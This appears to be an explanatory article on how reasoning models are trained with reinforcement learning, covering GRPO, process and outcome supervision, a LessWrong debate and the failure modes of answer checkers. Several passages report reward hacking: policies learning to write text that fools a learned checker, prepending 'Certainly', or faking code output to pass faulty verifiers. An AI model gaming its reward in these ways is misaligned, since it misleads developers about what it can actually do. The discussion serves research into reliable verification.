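# Can reasoning in language models be verified without external ground truth?

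## What is a feedback signal, and why does training on reasoning need one?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token of a text (a token is a word, part of a word, or a symbol) and writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Since late 2024, the leading developers have put much of their effort into models that reason, which means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Developers get this behaviour by having the model attempt many problems, scoring the attempts, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the feedback signal. If it carries no information about what is correct, training will strengthen whatever the score does measure, such as fluency or confidence. Ground truth is information about correctness that comes from outside the model, such as the known answer to a sum or the result of running the model's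 code on a test.

### Pretraining rewards likely text

Before any of this comes pretraining. A developer collects a very large body of text and, at each position in it, adjusts the model's parameters so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises

−Σ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the token at position t and π is the probability that the model gives it. The sum runs over whatever the text happens to contain. A web page on which "17 × 24 =" precedes "408" raises the probability of 408, and a page with the misprint 418 raises the probability of 418 by the same rule. Correct products are far more common in print than misprints, so a model picks up a good deal of arithmetic this way. The objective still contains no test of whether one line follows from another.

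Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would make errors even if it were pretrained on a corpus with no mistakes. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors must be at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Birthdays are the plainest case, because no pattern connects a person with a date. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus occur there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure doesn't apply to multiplication problems such as 17 × 24, which follow a pattern. But pretraining would still push a model toward guessing, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors but would fit the corpus very poorly.

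### From imitation to scored attempts

A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. For the product above it might run

17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408.

The prompt "Let's think step by step" can get a pretrained model to write out a chain of reasoning. To get better chains, a developer could pay people to write solutions and train the model to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model R1, objects that written solutions are hard to collect at scale and that imitating them limits the model to the level of the people who wrote them. Reinforcement learning replaces the written solutions with a score for the model's own output.

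In reinforcement learning the model goes by the name of policy, and one complete attempt at a problem is a rollout. Training looks for parameters θ that maximise the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[R(q, a)],

where q is a question from the training set, a is a rollout that the policy samples for it, and R is the reward, a number. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of where such rewards come from, keep two matters apart here. The source of the reward fixes what R is, and the optimiser fixes how far the parameters move in response. If R counted rhymes, the same optimiser would produce a model that rhymes.

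Much of the recent progress in mathematics and code has come from letting an automatic check supply R. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the check is called a verifier, a word that also covers people and models who judge correctness. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, moving the model toward the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. One example asks for the sum of the primes below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0, regardless of the text before the number. Another example asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the script runs the function on a few inputs, checking for instance that input 10 gives 55. Lambert worked on the project that coined the term and recalls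 that it was first called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" is the broader word, since many different programs can pass the same tests and no single one of them is the true answer.

Large gains in accuracy explain the enthusiasm for rewarding correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* rewarded correct final answers and the use of tags to mark off the reasoning, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. The accuracy of its experimental version, R1-Zero, on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

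### How a score becomes an update

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how often the policy succeeds on that problem anyway. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same question and compares each with the rest. If rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

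Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std,

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. The update makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. Two further terms in the full algorithm limit how far the policy can drift, but they add no information about correctness. *G3PO* (2026) notes that many regard GRPO as PPO's successor as the most widely adopted algorithm of its kind, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still relies on it.

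Suppose the policy attempts 17 × 24 eight times and reaches the correct answer, 408, twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. With k correct rollouts out of G, the standard deviation of such rewards is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The positive and negative values cancel, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 up to rounding.

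If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the update is a contrast between the right and the wrong rollouts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0 for a unanimous group, 0.43 when two out of eight are right, and at most 0.5, for an even split. This matters most on hard problems. When a policy solves a problem one time in twenty, all eight rollouts are wrong about two times in three. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups of eight at 44%. Of two well-known variants, Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero, but both need a verifier to mark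 the rollouts.

GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so every token of a correct rollout gets the same +1.73. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this from the reward arriving only at the end. The reward still to come is therefore the same at every token, and GRPO subtracts the same group mean from it each time, so the difference is also the same. The decisive step gets the same credit as the preamble, the filler and any false remark that didn't prevent a correct answer.

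*DRACO* (2026) gives an example from the training logs of an agent, a model that acts over many steps. In one seven-step rollout, steps four and six scored lower when checked against a list of criteria. Plain GRPO would have reinforced all seven steps equally per token. DRACO keeps the total reinforcement the same but reinforces each of the two best steps three times as much as each faulty one. The faulty steps still become somewhat more likely.

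Sampling many rollouts reduces the problem somewhat. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), an opening shared by several rollouts in effect earns their mean reward. Suppose four of the eight attempts at 17 × 24, including both correct ones, begin with "17 × 20 = 340". The shared opening then receives a total score of 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 ≈ +2.31, while the other four openings receive only −0.58 each. Training therefore reinforces a correct first step even though no verifier checked it. The effect lasts only while the rollouts share the same wording. Once a rollout diverges, each of its subsequent tokens receives that rollout's own score.

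### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision is feedback that depends only on the final answer. In the running example, it compares 408 with the answer key. Process supervision is feedback on the individual steps. It checks that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. A model trained to score steps in this way is a process reward model, or PRM.

*DeepSeekMath* tried both outcome and process supervision. Suppose two three-step rollouts both reach 340 and 68, but one correctly adds them to get 408 and the other gets 418. Outcome supervision gives +1 to every token of the correct rollout and −1 to every token of the other. Process supervision scores the six steps separately, giving five 1s and a 0. Normalising these scores in the same way makes each valid step worth +0.45 and the bad addition −2.24. *DeepSeekMath* then credits each token with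 the score of its own step plus the scores of all later steps. The bad addition gets −2.24, but the two valid steps before it get −1.34 and −1.79 because the mistake comes after them. Even perfect step scores therefore do not guarantee that every valid step is reinforced, since that also depends on how the algorithm assigns the scores to tokens.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of failure that correspond to outcome and process feedback: final-answer error and trace error (mistakes in the written steps). As a rule of thumb, it recommends outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. For example, someone who only wants the product of 17 and 24 can check the final answer, but a pupil learning multiplication also needs the steps to be right.

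### A game of Go and a proof in English

When a game of Go ends, a program can determine the winner without a judge by counting stones and surrounded territory. The rules define winning as coming out ahead in that count, so the feedback cannot be wrong about who won. A program can therefore play against itself as many times as needed and get an exact result each time. This is still outcome supervision, because the count does not identify the move that lost the game.

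A proof in English can't be scored by such a count. The statement to be proved is given in advance, so every rollout can end with the same last line, and comparing last lines doesn't distinguish a good proof from a bad one. The quality of the proof depends on its steps. A sentence such as "the general case follows similarly" may be a fair abbreviation or may skip the only difficult part, and no rule that operates on the words alone can determine which, so a mathematician has to read it. One can also translate the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step, but then someone must make sure that the translation is faithful.

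The word "verified" can be confusing because people use it to mean that the answer is right, that each step is valid, or that the written steps produced the answer.

A model's answer to 17 × 24 is easy to check against an answer key, but that check doesn't show whether the steps were valid. A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. It can also misread 24 as 42, calculate correctly from there, and get the wrong answer, 714.

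A model's reasoning steps can be valid without having caused its answer. For example, "17 × 24 = 408" may have appeared many times in the pretraining data, and the answer may have been determined before the model wrote any steps. Neither an answer key nor a step checker would detect this, because the steps are valid and the answer is right. Detecting it takes some kind of intervention, such as altering the steps to see whether the answer changes. Comparing probabilities provides only partial evidence. Yang and colleagues discuss a method that rewards a chain of thought according to how much more probable the reference answer is with the chain than without it, but they caution that this difference does not identify a causal effect. The cause matters less for a proof, which stays valid however the model produced it, than for someone reading the reasoning to find out why the model acted as it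 did.

### External, by degrees

"External" here means that the information does not come from the policy, which is the model being trained. Intrinsic rewards are at the opposite extreme. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) defines them as rewards that the model generates by itself, for instance from its own confidence or from agreement among its rollouts. Many cases fall between intrinsic rewards and a fully independent check.

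| Source of feedback | What comes from outside the policy | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | An answer fixed in advance | The key may be wrong, and it is silent about the steps |
| Test suite | The result of running the code | A faulty program may pass if the tests are thin |
| Proof checker | Fixed logical rules that apply to every step | The formal statement may differ from the intended one |
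| Human grader | The reader's own knowledge | Readers are slow and costly, and may miss errors in expert work |
| Another model | Separately trained parameters | It may share the policy's mistakes |

A feedback signal can be independent of the model being trained and still depend on people. Yang and colleagues rank training methods by how much continuing human work they need. An answer key ranks at the bottom, needing the most, because someone must supply a new answer for each new problem, yet it is fully external to the model. A proof checker is also external, and it needs no new human judgment for each proof. Using the model's own confidence as the signal also saves human work, but it gives up the outside evidence.

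The last row of the table covers a wide range. A judge from another developer, trained on different data, is somewhat external to the policy, while a copy of the policy is hardly external at all. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned judges for its reasoning tasks because its developers had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward without getting better at the task. *DeepSeek-V4*, a year and a half later, uses rules and tests for tasks that are easy to verify. For harder tasks, the policy itself is trained to judge and scores rollouts against rubrics. The rubric data and a small set of human annotations are external, but each individual score comes from the policy.

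## What is the objection that nothing in the training checks the logic?

If a policy scores its own rollouts, it is not obvious how training could teach it anything new. LGS, a pseudonymous commenter, raised this objection in early 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI safety. The forum collects LGS's side of the exchange on a page titled *All of LGS's Comments + Replies*.

The post under discussion, *Scaling inference*, was written soon after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. It noted that the accuracy of o1, o3's predecessor, on the AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power spent on answering. The author also initially expected reinforcement learning on chains of thought to amount to process supervision, which would have meant that the training checked the steps. The author withdrew this claim in a later edit, citing a comment by the forecaster Daniel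 Kokotajlo.

The top comment came from gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, and Willison (2025) reposted part of it on 16 January. gwern argued that much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for o3. Whenever an o1 session "finally stumbles into the right answer", the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean transcript. LGS replied by asking how anyone knows the answer is right. LGS granted that exact checks exist for board games, simple programs, formal proofs and problems in NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly even if finding them is slow. But LGS saw no way to check whether a book summary or a proof in English is correct, and so saw no assurance that a future model's long deliberation would beat its first guess.

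### The argument in premises

LGS never set the argument out formally. Put together from several comments, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning reliably improves only what its reward measures.
2. For most reasoning, no procedure decides whether the reasoning is correct.
3. A model that acts as grader contributes only what that model already knows.
4. That leaves human annotation, so progress can go only as far as people can annotate.

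The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. From this objection, LGS predicted that if the conjecture is about a thousand times harder than anything humans can currently annotate, "this type of training will never solve Riemann no matter how you scale." Doubt about an AI proof was common at the time. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted in July, the mathematician Daniel Litt said such a proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon and listed unclear rewards among the likely obstacles.

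AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but the forecast had two conditions. It applied only to training on questions and answers that people supply, and it assumed a very large gap in difficulty. The second condition is hard to test even in hindsight because difficulty has no agreed unit.

The argument also assumes, though LGS doesn't state it, that skill gained on problems people can annotate doesn't carry over to much harder ones. A pupil whose teacher has only marked three-digit multiplication may still multiply ten-digit numbers correctly, because the method is the same. If reasoning is like that, annotation limits the difficulty of the training problems but not of the problems the trained model can solve. LGS contrasted language models with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which never ran out of exact results to learn from.

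### What the other commenters proposed

The commenter wassname answered that in mathematics "the final answer is easy to evaluate". LGS responded by making up a problem, counting the solutions of x³ + y³ + xyz = 0 modulo 17¹⁷, and asked who knows the answer.

This is a good example because its difficulty depends so much on the size of the modulus. Modulo 17 there are 17³ = 4,913 triples to try, and a short script finds 273 solutions. Modulo 17¹⁷ there are about 6 × 10⁶² triples, too many for any computer to try. Counting the solutions would then require deriving a formula, and that derivation is the sort of reasoning that needs checking. Comparing the formula with brute-force counts modulo 17 and 17² would still expose many mistakes, though it wouldn't prove the formula right. So LGS's premise that no procedure decides correctness can be true even if some procedures rule out many wrong answers.

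A problem-setter can also start with the answer. For example, they can use a computer to quickly multiply two large primes, then ask for the factors of the product. They know the answer even though they may be unable to factor the product themselves. This lets people annotate some problems they could not solve. But it works only for problems that someone can construct backwards from the answer, and nobody knows how to do that for an open conjecture.

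wassname pointed to methods that score each intermediate step by how often attempts continuing from it reach a correct answer. LGS asked whose judgment that was. If a model decides which steps matter, the training can't go past what the model knows, and if a known answer decides, someone had to supply it. wassname conceded that one of these methods, rStar-Math, began by learning from the output of a much larger model, which is another source of outside information.

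Formal proof was a more promising suggestion. A third commenter, Petropolitan, argued that language models translate well between languages, including programming languages, so they should be able to translate English proofs into Lean, a formal proof language, without much difficulty. LGS thought this underestimated the task, and added that OpenAI could not have trained o1 and o3 on formal proofs anyway, because both made so many formally incorrect arguments. LGS had seen o1 reach the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every question of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

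Petropolitan tried it two months later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a difficult integral on the first attempt, and a numerical calculation agreed with the result. A second instance of the model then declined to promise a Lean proof. Lean requires side conditions, such as the continuity of a function, that the English solution left out, and each step needed the right theorem from a large library. Petropolitan couldn't get the library running, gave up, and conceded the point, but expected Google to solve the problem within a year or two. The episode tested one model's ability in the spring of 2025, not whether a proof checker is reliable once it has a formal proof.

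For tasks outside mathematics, wassname suggested scoring a summary by how well a model can reconstruct the book from it. One could measure how much more probable the book's text becomes when the model has read the summary first. The book is the ground truth, so no annotator is needed. But this rewards whatever helps predict the text. For a detective novel, a list of unusual names and places might score better than a readable account of the plot. The signal is external, but if training improves what the reward measures, as LGS assumes, it would improve something other than what most readers want from a summary. wassname also suggested having models build simulators, which take a lot of work to write but are easy to compare with the systems they simulate.

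Petropolitan disagreed with LGS about Lean but largely accepted LGS's view of everyday tasks. Nobody knows the right answer to a counterfactual question in history or economics. In laboratory biology the answers exist, but hundreds of easily made predictions a day are of little use if each takes months to test.

### Loose criteria first, strict ones later

In reply, gwern argued that developers should wait until the model is strong before applying stricter standards. Nearly every rollout fails on hard problems. If one in a thousand reaches the right answer, and the developer also requires every rollout to be a valid Lean proof, perhaps none will succeed and the policy will have nothing to learn from. Gwern preferred to let the model write anything at first, including digressions and changes of language, and keep the attempts that end correctly. Once the model is strong, the developer can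 return to the easiest problems with stricter criteria and work upward again. These could include requiring shorter transcripts, having a second model delete irrelevant parts, or asking for the proof in Lean and scoring it by whether it checks.

This explains how training can get started when good attempts are rare, and why loose reasoning survives it. But LGS fairly replied that keeping the rollouts with correct answers requires someone to come up with the questions and know the answers. LGS suspected that skilled human annotators were supplying both, and that so-called unsupervised reinforcement learning was in fact "quite supervised". Nobody in the thread had evidence from inside OpenAI to settle this.

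Elsewhere in the discussion, gwern's view was closer to LGS's than this exchange suggests. AlphaZero trained on a Go simulator that it could not exploit to get a false win. Most domains have no equivalent, so gwern expected the o1 approach to level off. Gwern also asked what, even in mathematics, would distinguish a valuable new theorem from a valid but worthless one.

A verifier that is only slightly wrong also causes trouble. In the thread, wassname quotes a finding from work on repeated sampling that, with a slightly imperfect verifier, performance on coding tasks often peaks and begins to fall after about ten attempts. To see why, suppose that a policy solves a problem one time in twenty, and that the checker passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 2,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 95 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is right only 51% of the time. If the policy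 succeeds one time in 200, the figure drops to about 9%. Sampling for longer yields more accepted answers, but they are no more trustworthy, and on the hardest problems they are mostly wrong.

### Kambhampati's outside critics

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, had reached a similar position from research on automated planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues treat a language model as a source of plausible guesses that it cannot reliably check. Their remedy, LLM-Modulo, is a loop in which the model proposes a plan and external critics examine it. Some critics are exact programs that test, for instance, whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it. Others, which may be language models, judge looser matters such as style. The system collects the criticisms into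 a new prompt, and the model tries again.

If the exact critics are sound, they guarantee that any plan they accept will work, however unreliable the model that proposed it. But they can't make the model propose a good plan. With an exact verifier and up to 15 rounds of criticism, GPT-4 scored 82% on Blocks World, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks, but only about 10% on the same puzzle disguised with unfamiliar names.

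Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo places the verifier around a finished model, while LGS was asking about the reward that shapes the model during training. A developer can use the same verifier in training by rewarding the proposals that pass. Something like this seems to have happened. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview later in 2024, it solved about 98% of the ordinary Blocks World problems and 53% of the disguised ones without a critic. Those results make the pessimism about what models can do unaided outdated. They don't undermine the claim that models need verifiers, because a model trained on checked answers received outside help during training.

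### Can a model learn anything from its own output?

A more general argument comes from information theory, and if it worked as often stated it would make LGS's premise about graders a theorem. Let W stand for some facts about the world, θ₀ for the parameters of a model, and θ₁ for its parameters after training on text that it wrote itself. Everything in that text came from θ₀ plus random sampling. The data-processing inequality then gives

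I(W; θ₁) ≤ I(W; θ₀),

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Reprocessing can lose information about W but can't add any.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.6. It writes 100 answers, and a developer trains it to match their frequencies without filtering them. The new probability might be 0.57 or 0.64, but on average it is still 0.6. After many rounds, chance variation moves it to 0 or 1, and the model is certain of its answer. Because the average hasn't changed, that answer is right with probability 0.6 and wrong with probability 0.4, so the model has become more confident but, on average, no more accurate.

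Hector Zenil, a researcher in algorithmic information theory, developed this line of thought in a 2026 paper on the limits of self-improvement in language models. He models repeated self-training as a dynamical system in which the share of outside data shrinks toward zero, and derives two kinds of decay: the outputs lose diversity, and the model's picture of the truth drifts like a random walk. He argues that reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers degrades in a similar way, and recommends combining language models with symbolic methods that search for programs that explain the data.

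The condition about outside data matters a great deal. If a verifier with access to W marks the model's answers, the inequality becomes

I(W; θ₁) ≤ I(W; θ₀) + H(V),

where H(V) is the entropy of the verdicts, assuming that the questions themselves bring no news about W. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit. When a quarter of the attempts pass it carries at most 0.81 bits, and when one in twenty passes, at most 0.29. This is a thin channel compared with reading a textbook, but it isn't closed, and training on known answers keeps it open.

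### Deduction and AlphaZero

A deeper problem with using the inequality against reasoning is that mutual information ignores the work needed to derive a conclusion from its premises. The expression 17 × 24 already determines 408, and the axioms of arithmetic determine every theorem that follows from them. By this measure, someone who knows the axioms gains nothing from reading a proof of even the hardest theorem. Someone who has a proof and knows a proof checker's rules also gains zero bits from its verdict, since the proof and the rules determine it. Because the measure gives no value to proving a theorem or checking the proof, it can't show that a model has nothing to gain from reasoning.

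Finding a proof can still be very hard. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* describes the search for proofs as the problem of deciding whether a statement is provable from given axioms, and argues that this is likely to stay difficult for machines as well as people. For first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, no algorithm can decide this for every statement. That result limits the search for proofs, but a program can check a complete formal proof mechanically, so the result does not support the claim that training on proofs must lack a reliable reward.

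The inequality does apply to facts that don't follow from information the model already has. For example, if a person's birthday was missing from the training data, the model can't work it out by reasoning for longer.

AlphaZero is the best-known case of improvement by deduction. Its developers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go and no human games. A neural network looked at each position and produced a probability for every move and an estimate v of the result. A search program used these to look ahead and arrive at better move probabilities, π. Training then pushed the network's own probabilities p toward π, and v toward the actual result z, by minimising

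(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a term that keeps the parameters small. The sum runs over the possible moves. In Shannon's sense the rules already contained perfect play, so AlphaZero learned nothing new about the world. It still became stronger than any human player.

The search used the rules to work out exactly what position each move led to, and the rules also determined the result, z, without error at the end of every game. If z had come from the network's own opinion of who was winning, training could have reinforced its misjudgments. The programmer also has to implement the rules correctly, since a bug in the scoring would have trained the network to excel at a slightly different game. A guest who was coding Go for an episode with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel studied the game first to avoid silly mistakes in implementing the rules.

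Self-play also solved LGS's other problem, finding a source of questions, because an improving opponent keeps posing harder ones. Other groups have since applied the algorithm outside games. One of its developers told Communications of the ACM that it has been used to plan chemical syntheses and control quantum systems.

A language model reasoning in English has no such exact rules to keep its steps valid. Deduction reveals what the premises contain only if the steps are valid. If each step has a 99% chance of being valid, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being valid throughout. The AlphaZero comparison therefore shows that a system can improve without taking in new facts, but it doesn't answer LGS's question about the judge.

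### What would count for or against each premise

Experiments can test whether training improves only what the reward measures by rewarding final answers and having someone read the steps, or by rewarding the steps directly and comparing the results. Proof checkers, program tests and physical measurements are evidence about how much reasoning lacks a procedure for deciding whether it is correct. Experiments can also test the premise about graders by having a model judge its own work, or learn from agreement among its own answers, without an answer key. The results depend partly on whether the model can recognise a good solution that it would rarely have produced.

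The supposed limit set by human annotation is harder to test. If a system solves a problem that no annotator could have solved, that is relevant evidence. How much it counts against LGS depends on which rewards the system was trained on, and on whether its skill carried over from easier problems or came from a checker that could also grade the hard ones.

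## What does a correct final answer show about the reasoning behind it?

Suppose that a rollout multiplies 17 by 24 like this:

17 × 20 = 350; 17 × 4 = 58; 350 + 58 = 408.

Both products are wrong, but 350 is 10 too high and 58 is 10 too low, so the errors cancel. The answer matches the key and earns the full reward. If this rollout were one of the two that reached 408 in the earlier group of eight, GRPO would give each of its tokens an advantage of +1.73, including the wrong products. A rollout in that group that found the correct products, 340 and 68, but added them up to 418 would get −0.58 on every token.

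A correct answer is some evidence of sound reasoning, and the evidence is stronger when unsound reasoning rarely reaches the same answer. A random guess is right one time in five on a question with five options, but is rarely right on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

### Where the answers come from

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early large trial of outcome supervision in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected about 8,500 school word problems with known answers, had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final number was right. A second model, now called an outcome reward model, learned to predict these labels without seeing the correct answers. For each new problem, it scored 100 attempts and the system submitted the highest-scoring one. They acknowledged that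 some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and their labels counted these as correct.

*STaR* (2022), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, used the answer key to train the model that writes the solutions. The model attempted each problem, and the researchers trained it on the chains of thought that reached the correct answer, then repeated the process. When the model missed a problem, they showed it the answer, asked for a chain leading to it, and trained on that chain as if the model had found it unaided. This makes use of hard problems that would otherwise provide no training data, but it also gives the model practice in justifying an answer it already has.

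STaR discarded failed attempts, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with answer matching at large scale in January 2025, and that November *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) described RLVR as the standard way to train models to reason. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

Many of the answer keys come from textbooks and contests, whose authors had already solved the problems. Programs can also generate puzzles and compute the answers. Research papers are a newer source that bears on LGS's question about who knows the answers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe how their testing platform, MathArena, uses an OpenAI model to extract questions that recent papers settle. In August 2026, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had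 resolved an open problem. Each edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review. Running the same procedures on older papers produced almost 6,000 questions for training. Human annotation can therefore cover harder problems than LGS supposed, with less money and labor. Mathematicians, some of them perhaps with AI assistance, still had to find the answers first.

### When the checker misjudges the answer

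An answer like 408 is easy to match to a key. The prompt usually includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, where a script can find it. But a correct answer may be written differently from the key, as with "1/2" and "0.5", or 90° and 0.5π. Programmers write rules for such cases, though they can't foresee them all.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a strong open model's answers to problems from four training datasets, using GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers also rejected an average of 14% of the right answers, and 22% on a more difficult dataset. Stronger models had more right answers rejected because they solve problems whose answers are complicated to write down, and a developer would most want to reinforce those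 successes.

Small differences in a checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. The audit also found a setup that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. It would reject 409 for 17 × 24 but accept 40,801 for 170 × 240.

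A language model can compare the two answers instead. MathArena replaced its rules with a model in August 2026, and on all earlier editions of its final-answer benchmark the new judge agreed with the correct label 99.65% of the time. That is a good result for a benchmark, where models aren't being trained against the judge. During training, the policy is rewarded whenever the judge wrongly accepts its answer. Huang and colleagues had a small model re-examine only the answers that the rules had rejected, which raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. When they fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker, it did better on a fixed set of answers but worse as a source of rewards, because the policy learned to write text that fooled it. In separate tests, such checkers sometimes accepted even empty characters and garbled text.

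A simple model shows why wrong rejections tend to do less harm. Suppose that the checker accepts a right answer with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false positive rate), at random in each case. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference between right and wrong answers matters, and on average that is

J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect checker has J = 1. One that accepts 86% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones has J = 0.86 − 0.01 = 0.85, so its signal is weaker but still in the right direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that errors mostly slow training down when J is above zero, but that the policy learns nothing useful when J is zero and gets worse when J is below zero.

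Real checkers, however, don't err at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added known faults to an exact checker. When the checker rejected right answers that contained a common formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as a model trained with a faultless checker. When the checker accepted near misses, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50, so almost all rollouts earned the same reward and learning stalled.

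Gupta and Joshi also had the checker accept any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code followed by an invented output, such as −33.0534 for a sum whose correct answer is 79.637. Its accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a faultless checker. Training had reinforced the imitation code along with the word. The initial error rate did not predict this, because a fault that the policy rarely triggers at first can end up shaping everything it writes.

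Some wrong acceptances are less destructive. Gupta and Joshi also summarise an experiment with ordinary, incomplete test suites for code, in which the errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems essentially unchanged. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines checkers that test only some of what matters. Their rejections are nearly always right, but a sizeable share of what they accept is wrong. Rule-based answer matchers tend to make the opposite error, rejecting answers that are correct.

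Even a perfect answer matcher only partly tests whether reasoning is sound. Valid steps from a correct reading of the problem can't lead to a false result, so a wrong answer means there is an error in the chain, but a right answer doesn't mean the chain is sound, as the 350 + 58 example shows.

### How often a right answer hides wrong reasoning

The best-known early warning that correct final answers may not reflect sound reasoning came from *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025). Leading models at the time matched top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. *Proof or Bluff?* tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs and mostly have no final answer to check. Each model tried each problem four times, and four graders with olympiad backgrounds marked the attempts out of seven, with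 two graders per problem. Seven models averaged 2 points or fewer out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored highest, at 12.6.

This gap overstates the problem somewhat, because the USAMO is also a harder contest than the AIME. The kinds of error are more informative. Models generalized from patterns in small cases without proof, which works well for finding a numerical answer but doesn't prove a theorem. They also treated crucial steps as trivial, and almost always presented their solutions as correct. On a problem whose answer is "all even numbers", the model QwQ worked out the right set but put only the number 2 in a box, apparently because its training had rewarded single boxed answers.

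In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often correct final answers come with valid proofs. They asked models for full solutions to 112 contest problems with definite answers, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and had experienced olympiad contestants judge the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were about equally good at getting the answer, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. The human labels are fairly reliable. Two judges who read the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each errs on about one proof in twenty.

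Smaller models more often reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. In *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, Schumann and Riezler (2025) sampled 32 reasoning chains per question from two Llama 3 models. They then used a language model, which they had tested against human judgments, to classify the reasoning in chains with the right answer as sound or unsound. The table shows how often a randomly chosen chain with the right answer had unsound reasoning.

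| Model | AQuA (algebra word problems) | MATH (contest problems) | GSM8K (school word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 53.0% | 54.3% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 18.5% | 36.7% | 9.8% |

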